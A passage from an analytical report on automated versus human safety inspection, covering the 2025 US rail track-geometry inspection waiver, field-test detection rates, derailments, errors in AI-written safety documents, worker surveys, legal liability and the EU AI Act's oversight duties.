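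The system's coverage, in the sense used earlier, is limited because track geometry leaves out much of what can go wrong. A cracked joint bar (the steel plate that connects two lengths of rail), a rotten tie or a missing fastener may not move the rails until it has weakened the track considerably. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), 12 senators count 17 other kinds of track problem that inspectors look for, including missing spikes and obstructions. The railways' association accepts that people are better at judging vegetation and turnouts, where trains switch from one track to another.

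Norfolk Southern (2025), one of the largest US freight railways, replies that many of these problems show up in the track geometry. Rotten ties, for example, let the rails spread. That is true, but the geometry may reveal a problem late. In one federal field test, at least one inspector noticed water washing away the stones under the track near a broken drainage pipe. The geometry system missed this because the rails had not yet moved enough.

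Cameras can cover some of the gap. Murphy (2026) reports that BNSF, another large freight railway, photographed 165,000 miles of track in a year with a system called THOR and found 1,900 defects. That is about 1.2 per 100 miles, but the count doesn't include any defects THOR missed. The 2025 waiver requires geometry measurement and leaves cameras optional.

### A field test of both methods

The example of the washed-out track comes from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) report *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017). The report is better evidence about missed defects than any of the later service records. The FRA, which regulates railway safety, compared the two inspection methods on 11 miles of track in Virginia and 13 miles in Texas.

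Four inspectors at each site rode the track in a road vehicle with rail wheels and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A geometry system on a similar vehicle covered the same track, and four experienced editors removed flags they considered false. An independent consultant examined the track before and after these runs, decided which problems were real and recorded any that both methods had missed. The table averages the individual detection rates at the two sites.

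| Condition of the track | Edited geometry data | Human inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition that needs maintenance | 14% | 39% |
| Safety-critical condition | 36% | 44% |
| Condition that needs maintenance and involves geometry | 36% | 46% |
| Safety-critical condition that involves geometry | 50% | 44% |

The geometry system and the inspectors each missed more than half of the problems in most categories. The geometry system raised false alarms on 0.7% of the sound stretches of track, compared with 8% for the inspectors. After accounting for false alarms, the system was better at finding dangerous geometry, while the inspectors were better at finding maintenance problems in general. Results also varied widely among inspectors. On the Texas track, one found 26 of 131 problems and another found 83.

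The test probably understates what both methods can do. The inspectors had to stay in the vehicle, although they would normally get out for a closer look. The geometry system's vehicle was too light to press the rails down as a train does, so weak ties were harder to detect. The equipment is also about a decade old.

A high miss rate does less harm when inspections are frequent. Suppose each visual inspection finds 44% of safety-critical conditions and misses are independent. After four weeks, inspectors would still have missed about 1% of these conditions with two inspections a week, 10% with one a week and 31% with one every two weeks. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, as the repeated misses at the Palisades nuclear plant suggest, so more defects would remain undetected at every frequency.

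### From test programmes to a waiver

The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) wrote in its letter granting the waiver that in 2018 it had approved programmes in which the largest freight railways combined geometry measurement with different frequencies of visual inspection. The track workers' union challenged BNSF's programme, but the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, denied its petition.

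BNSF moved from its test programme to a waiver in early 2021. The waiver covered 4,635 miles of track on the Chicago to Los Angeles route, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. That July, BNSF asked to add another 4,717 miles, and the FRA refused. An appeals court found the refusal arbitrary in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2023). The FRA reconsidered and refused again, but the same court reversed that decision too (Bloomberg Law, *BNSF Can Expand Track Inspection Technology, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2024).

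The FRA rejected Norfolk Southern's request for a similar waiver in 2022 and had not ruled on the railway's appeal for reconsideration by December 2025. The agency also ended the remaining test programmes.

An advisory group on track standards met 11 times to review the results. In October 2023, the FRA told the group that the programmes had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" and that wider use would allow a fuller assessment. The group saw no way to agree on a recommendation, and its task ended in March 2024. Several railways had never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could show whether adding geometry runs helps, but not whether removing human inspections is safe.

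In April 2025, Gordon petitioned the FRA on behalf of the railways' association to let all its members cut visual inspections to two a month (*TGMS Waiver Petition*, 2025). The FRA granted a more cautious version of the waiver on 5 December 2025.

| Term | Existing rule | Association's request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week on busier lines | Two a month | One a week |
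| Geometry runs | None required on ordinary freight lines | One a month | One a month |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to protect trains from a defect | Immediately when an inspector finds it | 72 hours after the test, 48 if severe | 24 hours after notification, immediately if severe |
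| Return to full visual inspection | Not applicable | After two months in a row over a limit | The next inspection week |

US track has nine classes, and the higher ones allow faster trains. A geometry defect is a measurement that fails the standard for the track's class. It is severe if the track would have to drop two or more classes to comply. Railways can protect trains by repairing the track or slowing the trains.

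A person trained and qualified by the railway must review all the geometry data. Every flag counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it is an error, and staff must then verify every defect on the track. These field checks reveal false alarms but not missed defects, and staff may never check a flag that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. The editors in the 2017 test had a similar job, and the FRA suspected that training or reprimands had made them too keen to avoid false alarms.

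The 24-hour limit is also less strict than it looks, because it starts when the reviewer validates the data, and the waiver requires only that validation happen promptly. The 72-hour limit that the association proposed would have started at the test itself.

The waiver lasts five years. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes it as an expanded field test to collect safety data. Railways must send the FRA monthly reports on their inspections, defects and derailments, and the agency is to publish them with its own analysis. After the first year, the FRA will consider whether to allow fewer visual inspections.

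### Automatic return to human inspection

The waiver's most useful feature is that a railway loses its permission automatically, without the FRA first having to prove that the track is dangerous. The railway must calculate both defect rates by the Saturday after a geometry run. If either is above the limit, two visual inspections a week resume the next week and continue until the rate is back within the limit. The FRA rejected the association's proposal for a two-month delay because that did not adequately address the risk of derailment.

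A railway has a financial reason to stay within the limits. Norfolk Southern estimates that one inspection vehicle travelling at 15 miles per hour on a single-track line takes up the time of 1.3 to 3 trains. Dropping four inspections a month would therefore make room for about 5 to 12 more trains a month, and a railway that exceeds a limit loses that capacity.

But the limits count only geometry defects. A line with hundreds of missing fasteners could keep its reduced inspections as long as the rails were in the right place. Faulty measuring equipment could also make the track look better than it is. If a sensor stopped detecting half the defects, the recorded rate would halve, and the railway would be less likely to have to restore human inspections. The FRA can guard against this by running its own geometry cars over the same track and comparing the results.

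A group of lines can have an average defect rate within the limit even if one line has many defects. Railways propose how to group their lines when calculating the rates, and they can change the groups only once a year. Suppose a group has 1,000 miles of track, with 15 defects on one 100-mile line and four on the other 900 miles. The average is 1.9 per 100 miles, just within the limit. The group would still fail if two of those defects were severe, because a second limit allows only one severe defect per 1,000 miles.

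The main limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles also allows track to get much worse. Gordon reports an average of 0.24 defects per 100 miles over the life of the earlier programmes. A line at that level could see its defect rate rise about eightfold before reaching the limit.

The FRA can pause the waiver for other reasons, such as derailments caused by the track or large discrepancies between its inspectors' findings and the railway's. These powers cover more than the automatic limits do, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act.

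### Two hundred defects for every one

The industry claims that automated inspection "identified two hundred defects for every one identified by visual inspection". Gordon takes this from a ruling in which the court attributes it to the FRA's findings on BNSF's programme. The association shortens it to "200 times more defects" in its fact sheet.

The two methods don't look for the same defects, so the ratio is weak evidence on whether one can replace the other. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025) reports that, before the tests, visual inspectors on the lines in the test programmes recorded 422 geometry defects and 10,645 defects of other kinds (96% of the total). The ratio can only be about geometry, which is what the machines measure, because 200 times the inspectors' total would be 2.2 million defects.

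The evidence that automated inspection has an advantage is strong for track geometry. Trains reports that even the track workers' union agreed that automated cars found more defects than visual inspections. That is a good reason to require geometry runs, but whether it is also a reason to cut visual inspections depends on the other 96%.

The association also cites a 92% fall in geometry defects during the programmes, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. Part of such a drop can come from testing more often. Suppose 12 defects develop on a 100-mile line each year and the railway repairs whatever it finds. One test a year finds all 12, but monthly tests find an average of one each, so the rate per 100 miles tested also falls by 92%, even though the track deteriorates as fast as before. Monthly testing is still much safer, because the average defect lasts two weeks instead of six months.

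BNSF Railway (2021) told North Dakota legislators that its defect rate in the state had fallen from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles tested, or by 81%. Over the same period, it increased its testing from 9,380 to 23,212 miles, so the number of defects it found fell from about 1,157 to 539, or by 53%. This is still a large improvement, but smaller than the fall in the rate.

Norfolk Southern's test is more informative because the railway ran at least three geometry tests a month throughout. The test covered about 1,042 miles between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio, for 18 months. The railway cut visual inspections from two a week to one a week after three months, and to two a month after six. Geometry defects fell from 0.11 per 100 miles to 0.04 and then 0.02.

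With exactly three tests a month, these rates would mean only about 10, 4 and 8 defects. The first drop could easily be chance, but the difference between the first and last phases probably isn't, since the last phase lasted four times as long. However, the first tests may have found defects that had built up before the programme started, and the railway gives no figures for similar lines where it kept inspecting at the old rate.

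Norfolk Southern also argues that other methods catch some of the defects that geometry measurements miss. It says the signal system detected most of the few broken rails during the test, while the required visual inspections detected none. X-ray equipment finds rotten ties, which decay over months or years, and separate rules require special inspections after storms. These are good arguments about broken rails, ties and storm damage, but they are less convincing for loose fasteners, for which the railway names no other detection method.

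### Objections from unions, passengers and senators

SMART-TD (2025), a transport union, strongly opposed the petition. The Rail Passengers Association supported wider use of automated inspection but objected to cutting visual inspections, because the technology misses some kinds of defect. The senators took a similar position, asking the FRA to require the technology without relaxing the rules. Unions also have jobs at stake, as FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* notes, but this does not affect whether the system can detect a missing spike.

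The track workers' union claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can detect the other 74%. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes these figures without explaining how the union arrived at them. They may be shares of defect types. The FRA's limits cover six types of geometry measurement, and the senators list 17 other kinds of problem. Six out of 23 is 26%. If so, the figures don't show what share of actual defects a geometry system would miss, because some types are much more common than others.

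Both sides could cite the 2021 Amtrak derailment at Joplin, Montana, which killed three people. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that federal accident investigators partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which an inspector had probably missed because of his workload. More automation could relieve inspectors of some of that work. But the senators quote the investigators' conclusion that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

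The FRA's compromise addresses part of the objection by keeping one visual inspection a week, twice as many as the industry wanted, and leaving the other required inspections in place. But a fastener that comes loose just after an inspection can now go seven days before anyone looks at it again, instead of three or four.

### Derailments in Altoona and Toronto

Four Norfolk Southern trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026. About 65 cars left the track on 6 February, 17 on 7 March and 12 on 11 August, according to WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026). The fourth derailment was on 23 October. The Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026) reports that the local congressman then asked the railway and the FRA for an explanation.

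The union says the waiver began to apply to this line on 2 August. The first two derailments happened months earlier, so the waiver can't explain them. Norfolk Southern attributed one to a mechanical fault and the other to the track. The railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspection only as a supplement. If so, the August and October derailments can't be evidence about the effect of fewer human inspections, even if investigators trace them to the track.

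The FRA's letter says that a railway's data cannot show that reducing visual inspections is safe unless the railway has reduced them. Railways therefore have to report how much they actually reduced them. For the same reason, a year without derailments at Altoona would not have been evidence for the waiver.

The derailment of a GO Transit commuter train outside Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026 is evidence of the opposite weakness, in visual inspection. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) describes the findings of Metrolinx, which runs the service. Screws were loose, missing or degraded on nine ties in a row, and the rail shifted by about 3.5 centimetres. Each plate had two screws, although a standard introduced the year before required four.

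Metrolinx found that visual inspections could not reliably determine how firmly the remaining screws held the rail. It ran geometry tests only once a year, and the derailment happened before the next one was due. A monthly test might have detected the rail moving, depending on how quickly it shifted. A closer inspection might have found the missing screws before the rail moved. The case supports using both methods rather than replacing either.

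### What the service records can show

Defect counts from service are hard to interpret because inspections and maintenance change at the same time. Norfolk Southern cites a drop in the defects that federal inspectors found by eye as evidence that its programme worked. The Reason Foundation cites a 39% rise in the non-geometry defects that railway inspectors found, from 10,645 to 14,831, as evidence that automation let them concentrate on the work they do best.

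Both sets of figures could be right. If railway inspectors find and repair more defects, federal inspectors will find fewer afterwards. But a rise in the number of defects found could also mean that the track got worse, and a fall could mean that inspectors searched less thoroughly. The federal figures are more useful because they come from inspections the railway did not carry out, but they leave out any defects the federal inspectors missed.

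Derailments are a better measure in one respect, because they don't go unnoticed. The Reason Foundation reports that track-caused derailments on the lines in the test programmes fell from 11 to three a year. The analysis comes from a research company owned by the railways' association. If these are counts for single years, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. None of the three derailments happened while visual inspections were reduced, and two happened while inspectors were still visiting twice a week. The drop is therefore partly evidence for adding geometry runs, whose value few people dispute.

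Derailments are also too rare to reveal a moderate increase in risk quickly. On lines that average three a year, a 50% increase would add one or two a year. The FRA would need about ten years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. The waiver will cover more track, which should shorten that time. A column in FreightWaves reports that CSX alone planned to use the waiver on more than 4,500 miles of track from 1 July 2026, but that would have provided only four months of data by the end of October.

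The FRA could learn more by taking a group of similar lines, cutting visual inspections from two a week to one on a random selection of them, and running monthly geometry tests on all of them. Its own inspectors could then examine random stretches on foot without knowing which line was in which group. From the number of missing fasteners and other defects they found, the FRA could tell whether the second weekly inspection makes a difference much sooner than it could from derailments.

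The geometry system needs a separate test. The 2017 report describes a 500-foot track in Colorado, built with FRA funding, where engineers can move the rails by known amounts. The examiners would know the right answers, as in the nuclear industry's qualification tests. Regularly running each system over such a track would expose a faulty sensor, whose readings would look like an improvement in the track in the monthly reports.

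## Failure reports, surveys and legal responsibility

The railway waiver specifies in advance which results will bring back full human inspection. Most workplaces that use AI for safety have nothing comparable, so a failure is discovered only if someone happens to look. Two cases reported in 2026 concern safety documents that AI wrote or seems to have written. In both, people relied on the document without examining what it described, which is also how a violation missed by an AI checker goes unnoticed.

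### Documents that nobody compared with reality

CHIRP Maritime runs an anonymous reporting scheme for safety problems at sea. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an audit requested by the captain of a large private yacht. The auditors found that some of the yacht's procedures referred to equipment it did not have, including an electronic chart display. They also thought that several documents came from AI tools and had not been reviewed enough to make them fit the vessel.

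AI's role in the mismatch is an inference. The published account reports the mismatch but gives no evidence of who or what wrote the documents, and a manual copied from another yacht would have had the same fault. Several of the more dangerous problems had no apparent connection to AI. The units that release the life rafts if the yacht sinks had expired, the electronic charts were over a year out of date, and the crew had held no emergency drills before the audit. CHIRP calls the gap between paperwork and practice a common challenge across the industry.

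A checker that compared the yacht's manuals with a list of required procedures might well have passed them, since they looked professional. Someone found the error only by comparing the manuals with the equipment on board.

AI's role is clearer in an FDA case because the company told the inspectors about it. The FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) followed an inspection of a drug factory in Livonia, Michigan. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0*, the company used AI agents to write product specifications, operating procedures and production records, and its quality unit did not review these documents.

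NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the FDA as telling the company that it had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance. As an example, the FDA said the company had not carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. ParanoiaIQ's *Regulatory Intelligence Brief* (2026) quotes the owner as saying that the AI agent "never told them it was required". The newsletter is anonymous, which makes it a weak source for exact words, but if the quotation is right, this was an omission error of the kind described earlier.

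The FDA found several other violations, so the factory might have failed its inspection even if it had not used AI. It has since stopped producing drugs, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) says the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI. The rule the FDA applied is older than these tools and makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, whoever wrote them.

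The consultancy Antea Group gives two more examples in an article distributed by ACCESS Newswire (2026). In one, a client's AI research listed regulations that did not apply to the client. In the other, an AI tool used details from neighbouring jurisdictions to give a convincing description of a new regulation that did not exist in the country in question. Both errors resemble false alarms, since they create work to meet requirements that do not apply.

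Antea considers it more dangerous when AI leaves out a critical requirement, but gives no example. The lack of an example is not surprising, because nobody looks up a rule they have never heard of, whereas anyone who looks up an invented regulation will discover the mistake. Any collection of reported failures will therefore undercount omissions.

These cases show how errors get through, but not how often. They also can't show whether people working without AI would make fewer errors, because nobody counted the errors in comparable documents written without it.

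### The TRADESAFE survey

TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices (which keep a machine switched off during repairs) and other safety equipment, has tried to measure how common such errors are. Tilo's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) dates the survey's publication to 6 October.

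In the survey, 36% of workers said they had come across an AI-written safety document that was out of date, vague or missing a step about a hazard. This definition groups vague wording with omissions that could kill someone. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error.

| Outcome that workers linked to an AI error | Share |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
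| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |
| Any of these | 20% |

The separate outcomes add up to 32%, so some workers reported more than one. If the 3% refers to all 514 workers, that is about 15 people, and some of them may have seen the same accident.

Workers may not always have known which documents AI had written. Only 399 of them could see how their organisation produces safety documents, and 51% of those, or about 203, said it used generative AI. If the 36% refers to the whole sample, about 185 workers had seen a faulty AI document, nearly as many as knew that their employer used AI for this purpose. Some may have remembered documents from earlier jobs. Others may have guessed that a bad document came from AI, as the yacht's auditors did.

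The 36% is a share of workers, not an error rate for documents. If each worker had seen five AI-generated documents and errors were independent, an error rate of about 8.5% per document would lead 36% of workers to see at least one error. If each had seen 50, a rate of 0.9% would be enough. Tilo reports no matching question about errors in documents written by people, so the survey can't show that AI made safety documents worse.

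The answers about review are more useful because they show disagreement within workplaces. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) restates the last figure as 77% of safety professionals not reporting such a review, but this group may include people who did not know. Tilo does not give the number of respondents in each role. If there were only 40 safety professionals, the 95% confidence interval for their 23% would run from about 13% to 38%, still far below the leaders' 74%.

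TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment on blame. Workers were randomly assigned to read about a flawed safety procedure described as written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by AI without review. When the unreviewed draft caused a serious injury, 56% of workers held company leaders or the safety department responsible, compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed draft. If the three groups were the same size, the gap between the reviewed and unreviewed drafts would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could.

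TRADESAFE has a commercial reason to publicise workplace dangers, though it does not obviously profit from making AI look bad. The larger weakness is that the survey relies on workers' memories, and nobody inspected the documents.

### Other surveys

The closest thing to an independent comparison comes from the National Safety Council (2026), a US non-profit, although it worked with a software vendor, Wolters Kluwer Enablon. Their report, *The Safety Shift* (2026), describes a 15-minute online survey of 1,053 people responsible for workplace safety, carried out in February and March. Of these, 65% named overreliance on AI as a key risk. This result measures concern, and the council's announcement gives no figure for errors or injuries.

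Evotix, another safety software company, and the What Works Institute surveyed 135 safety leaders in North America and Europe. Of these, 59% said their organisations used AI outputs for safety decisions. Within that group, 97% reported that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but only 44% (about 35 people) said that reviewers had explicit authority to disagree with the AI and document the disagreement. These answers all came from leaders, who in TRADESAFE's survey were the group most likely to believe that reviews take place.

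Workers outside safety departments seem to check even less. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers conducted for O'Reilly, which sells training. Only 24% verified an AI answer before going ahead, and 39% had acted on one that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. Presumably few of those answers concerned safety.

Estimates of how widely safety departments use AI vary greatly. The National Safety Council found that 82% had at least limited integration of AI. In HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026), only one in ten UK respondents said they actively used it. R&I's *Safety Leaders Build A.I. Programs Slowly as Ethics and Data Gaps Persist* cites an American Society of Safety Professionals figure of 5%, which counts only organisations with full integration. Because these estimates differ so much,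 it is not possible to calculate a rate of injuries per use.

### The employer

In the United States, an employer whose checker misses a hazard can't transfer its legal duty to a vendor or an algorithm, according to lawyers writing in the National Law Review. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The lawyers add that OSHA, which enforces the Act, has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes.

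To penalise an employer for violating a particular safety standard, OSHA generally has to show that the employer knew of the violation or could have known with reasonable diligence. An employer whose AI checker missed a violation could argue that it was diligent because the checker had passed the item. The argument would presumably be stronger if the employer had measured the checker's miss rate than if it had relied on the vendor's advertised accuracy.

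Some rules explicitly require a person to do the inspection. Under OSHA's lockout standard, an authorised employee who does not use the procedure being inspected must inspect it at least once a year, and the employer must record who did so. This is stricter than requiring a signature on the document, because the inspector has to look at how people carry out the procedure.

A correct flag can also create liability. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, considers a tool that repeatedly identifies one work zone as a high risk for falls. If the company adds no protection and a worker is injured in a fall there, the worker may argue that the company knowingly tolerated the hazard, and in some places may seek punitive damages.

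An employer worried about lawsuits might prefer a less sensitive checker, even though it would miss more hazards, because an ignored flag leaves a record that a lawyer can use in court and a missed violation does not. Recording a reason for every dismissed flag is a better defence, and it also shows which rules cause the most false alarms.

### The building official and the engineer

The building official decides whether to grant a building permit. The International Building Code, a model code that US states and cities adopt with their own changes, requires the official to examine the plans or have them examined, and to determine whether the design complies. This allows software to help with the review but does not give it authority to approve a design.

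Under the model code, a permit does not authorise a violation of the code, and the official can order the owner to correct a violation even after approving it. The code also protects officials from personal liability when they act in good faith, and many states limit negligence claims against local governments. If an office accepts a checker's wrong pass, the owner, the designer, the builder or the people inside will therefore bear most of the consequences. This is a reason for someone outside the office to set the acceptable miss rate.

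US licensing laws generally allow engineers to seal only work that they prepared or closely supervised, a condition known as "responsible charge". An engineer who seals a design after a checker passes it is as personally responsible for it as if no checker had been used.

The best-known case on what an engineer's seal means followed the 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held the walkways up had doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody there calculated whether the connection would hold. In Duncan v. Missouri Board (1988), a state appeals court upheld discipline against both the project engineer and the senior engineer whose seal was on the structural drawings. The seal made it clear who was responsible, but it had not led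 anyone to do the calculation. The collapse also shows that people can approve dangerous designs without using AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex. The table shows how some possible checkers might be classed under these tests. These classifications are interpretations of the Act, not rulings.

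| Use of AI | Probable classification | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a lift that needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the operation of an electricity, gas, heating or water supply | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Cameras that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, including whether they wear helmets | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
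| Plan checker in a permit office | Not high-risk, because the list does not include building permits | None |
| Software that reads ultrasonic scans from a nuclear plant | Uncertain, because it supports an inspection but may not be a component of the plant | 2 December 2027 if it counts |

The third annex is narrower than its purpose might suggest, since its infrastructure entry names road traffic but not railways. Listed systems can also be exempt from the classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. A checker used as a second reader of finished inspections might qualify for this exemption, but one whose passes nobody examines would have a much weaker case.

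Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article specifically mentions. Awareness is probably not enough, since training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the experiment described earlier. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Evotix's figures are typical, many organisations that have a human reviewer would still fail the authority requirement.

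Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The article sets no minimum level and does not mention the miss rate, so a buyer should ask for the miss rate separately.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 to systems on the list and in August 2027 to those in products. A 2026 amendment postponed the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Until then, a European company that buys a high-risk checker can't rely on the Act to make the provider state the checker's accuracy.

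### When a signature counts as verification

TRADESAFE's Herbert Post told Tilo that a lockout procedure needs a named person who signs it and answers for it. Only 18% of the surveyed workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Naming someone would make clear whom to ask after an accident, but it would count as human verification only if that person was qualified and had the time, evidence and authority to examine the item itself.

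Suppose an official signs 20 permits in an eight-hour day, and each involves 22 automated checks, the average in Seattle's trial of design rules. That leaves about 65 seconds per check, including the time to find the right drawing. This may be enough to confirm a door width, but not to trace an escape route through a large building. The official can confirm a sample of the checks, and should state which ones when signing.

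More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary evidence. A manager ashore could read the manuals for a week without learning that the yacht had no electronic chart display. Reviewers without that evidence judge a document by what they can see in it. Training slides from Michigan Tech warn that understaffed teams reviewing AI-generated procedures rely too heavily on grammar and layout, which are usually the best parts of an AI draft. This warning is not an experimental result, but it fits the yacht's professional-looking manuals.

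The reviewer's competence also matters. If Purolea's owner did not know that process validation was required, signing every page would not have revealed that it was missing. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* recommends identifying the jurisdiction and verifying the sources as part of a review. Reviewers have a chance of noticing an omission if they start from the regulation and look for each requirement in the document, but almost none if they only read the document for mistakes.

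Under the earlier cost rule, an empty signature has no benefit, because a signatory who doesn't look at the item can't find a violation the checker missed. The organisation still pays for the signature. The threat of blame may not help much, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors.

An organisation can test whether signatories check the documents they sign by planting a few errors before the documents reach them and removing the errors before anyone uses the documents. Five errors are enough to identify someone who never looks, because a signatory who finds 80% of such errors would miss all five only 0.03% of the time, if the misses are independent. When a signatory misses all five, the organisation should assume that the AI checker is already working unsupervised.
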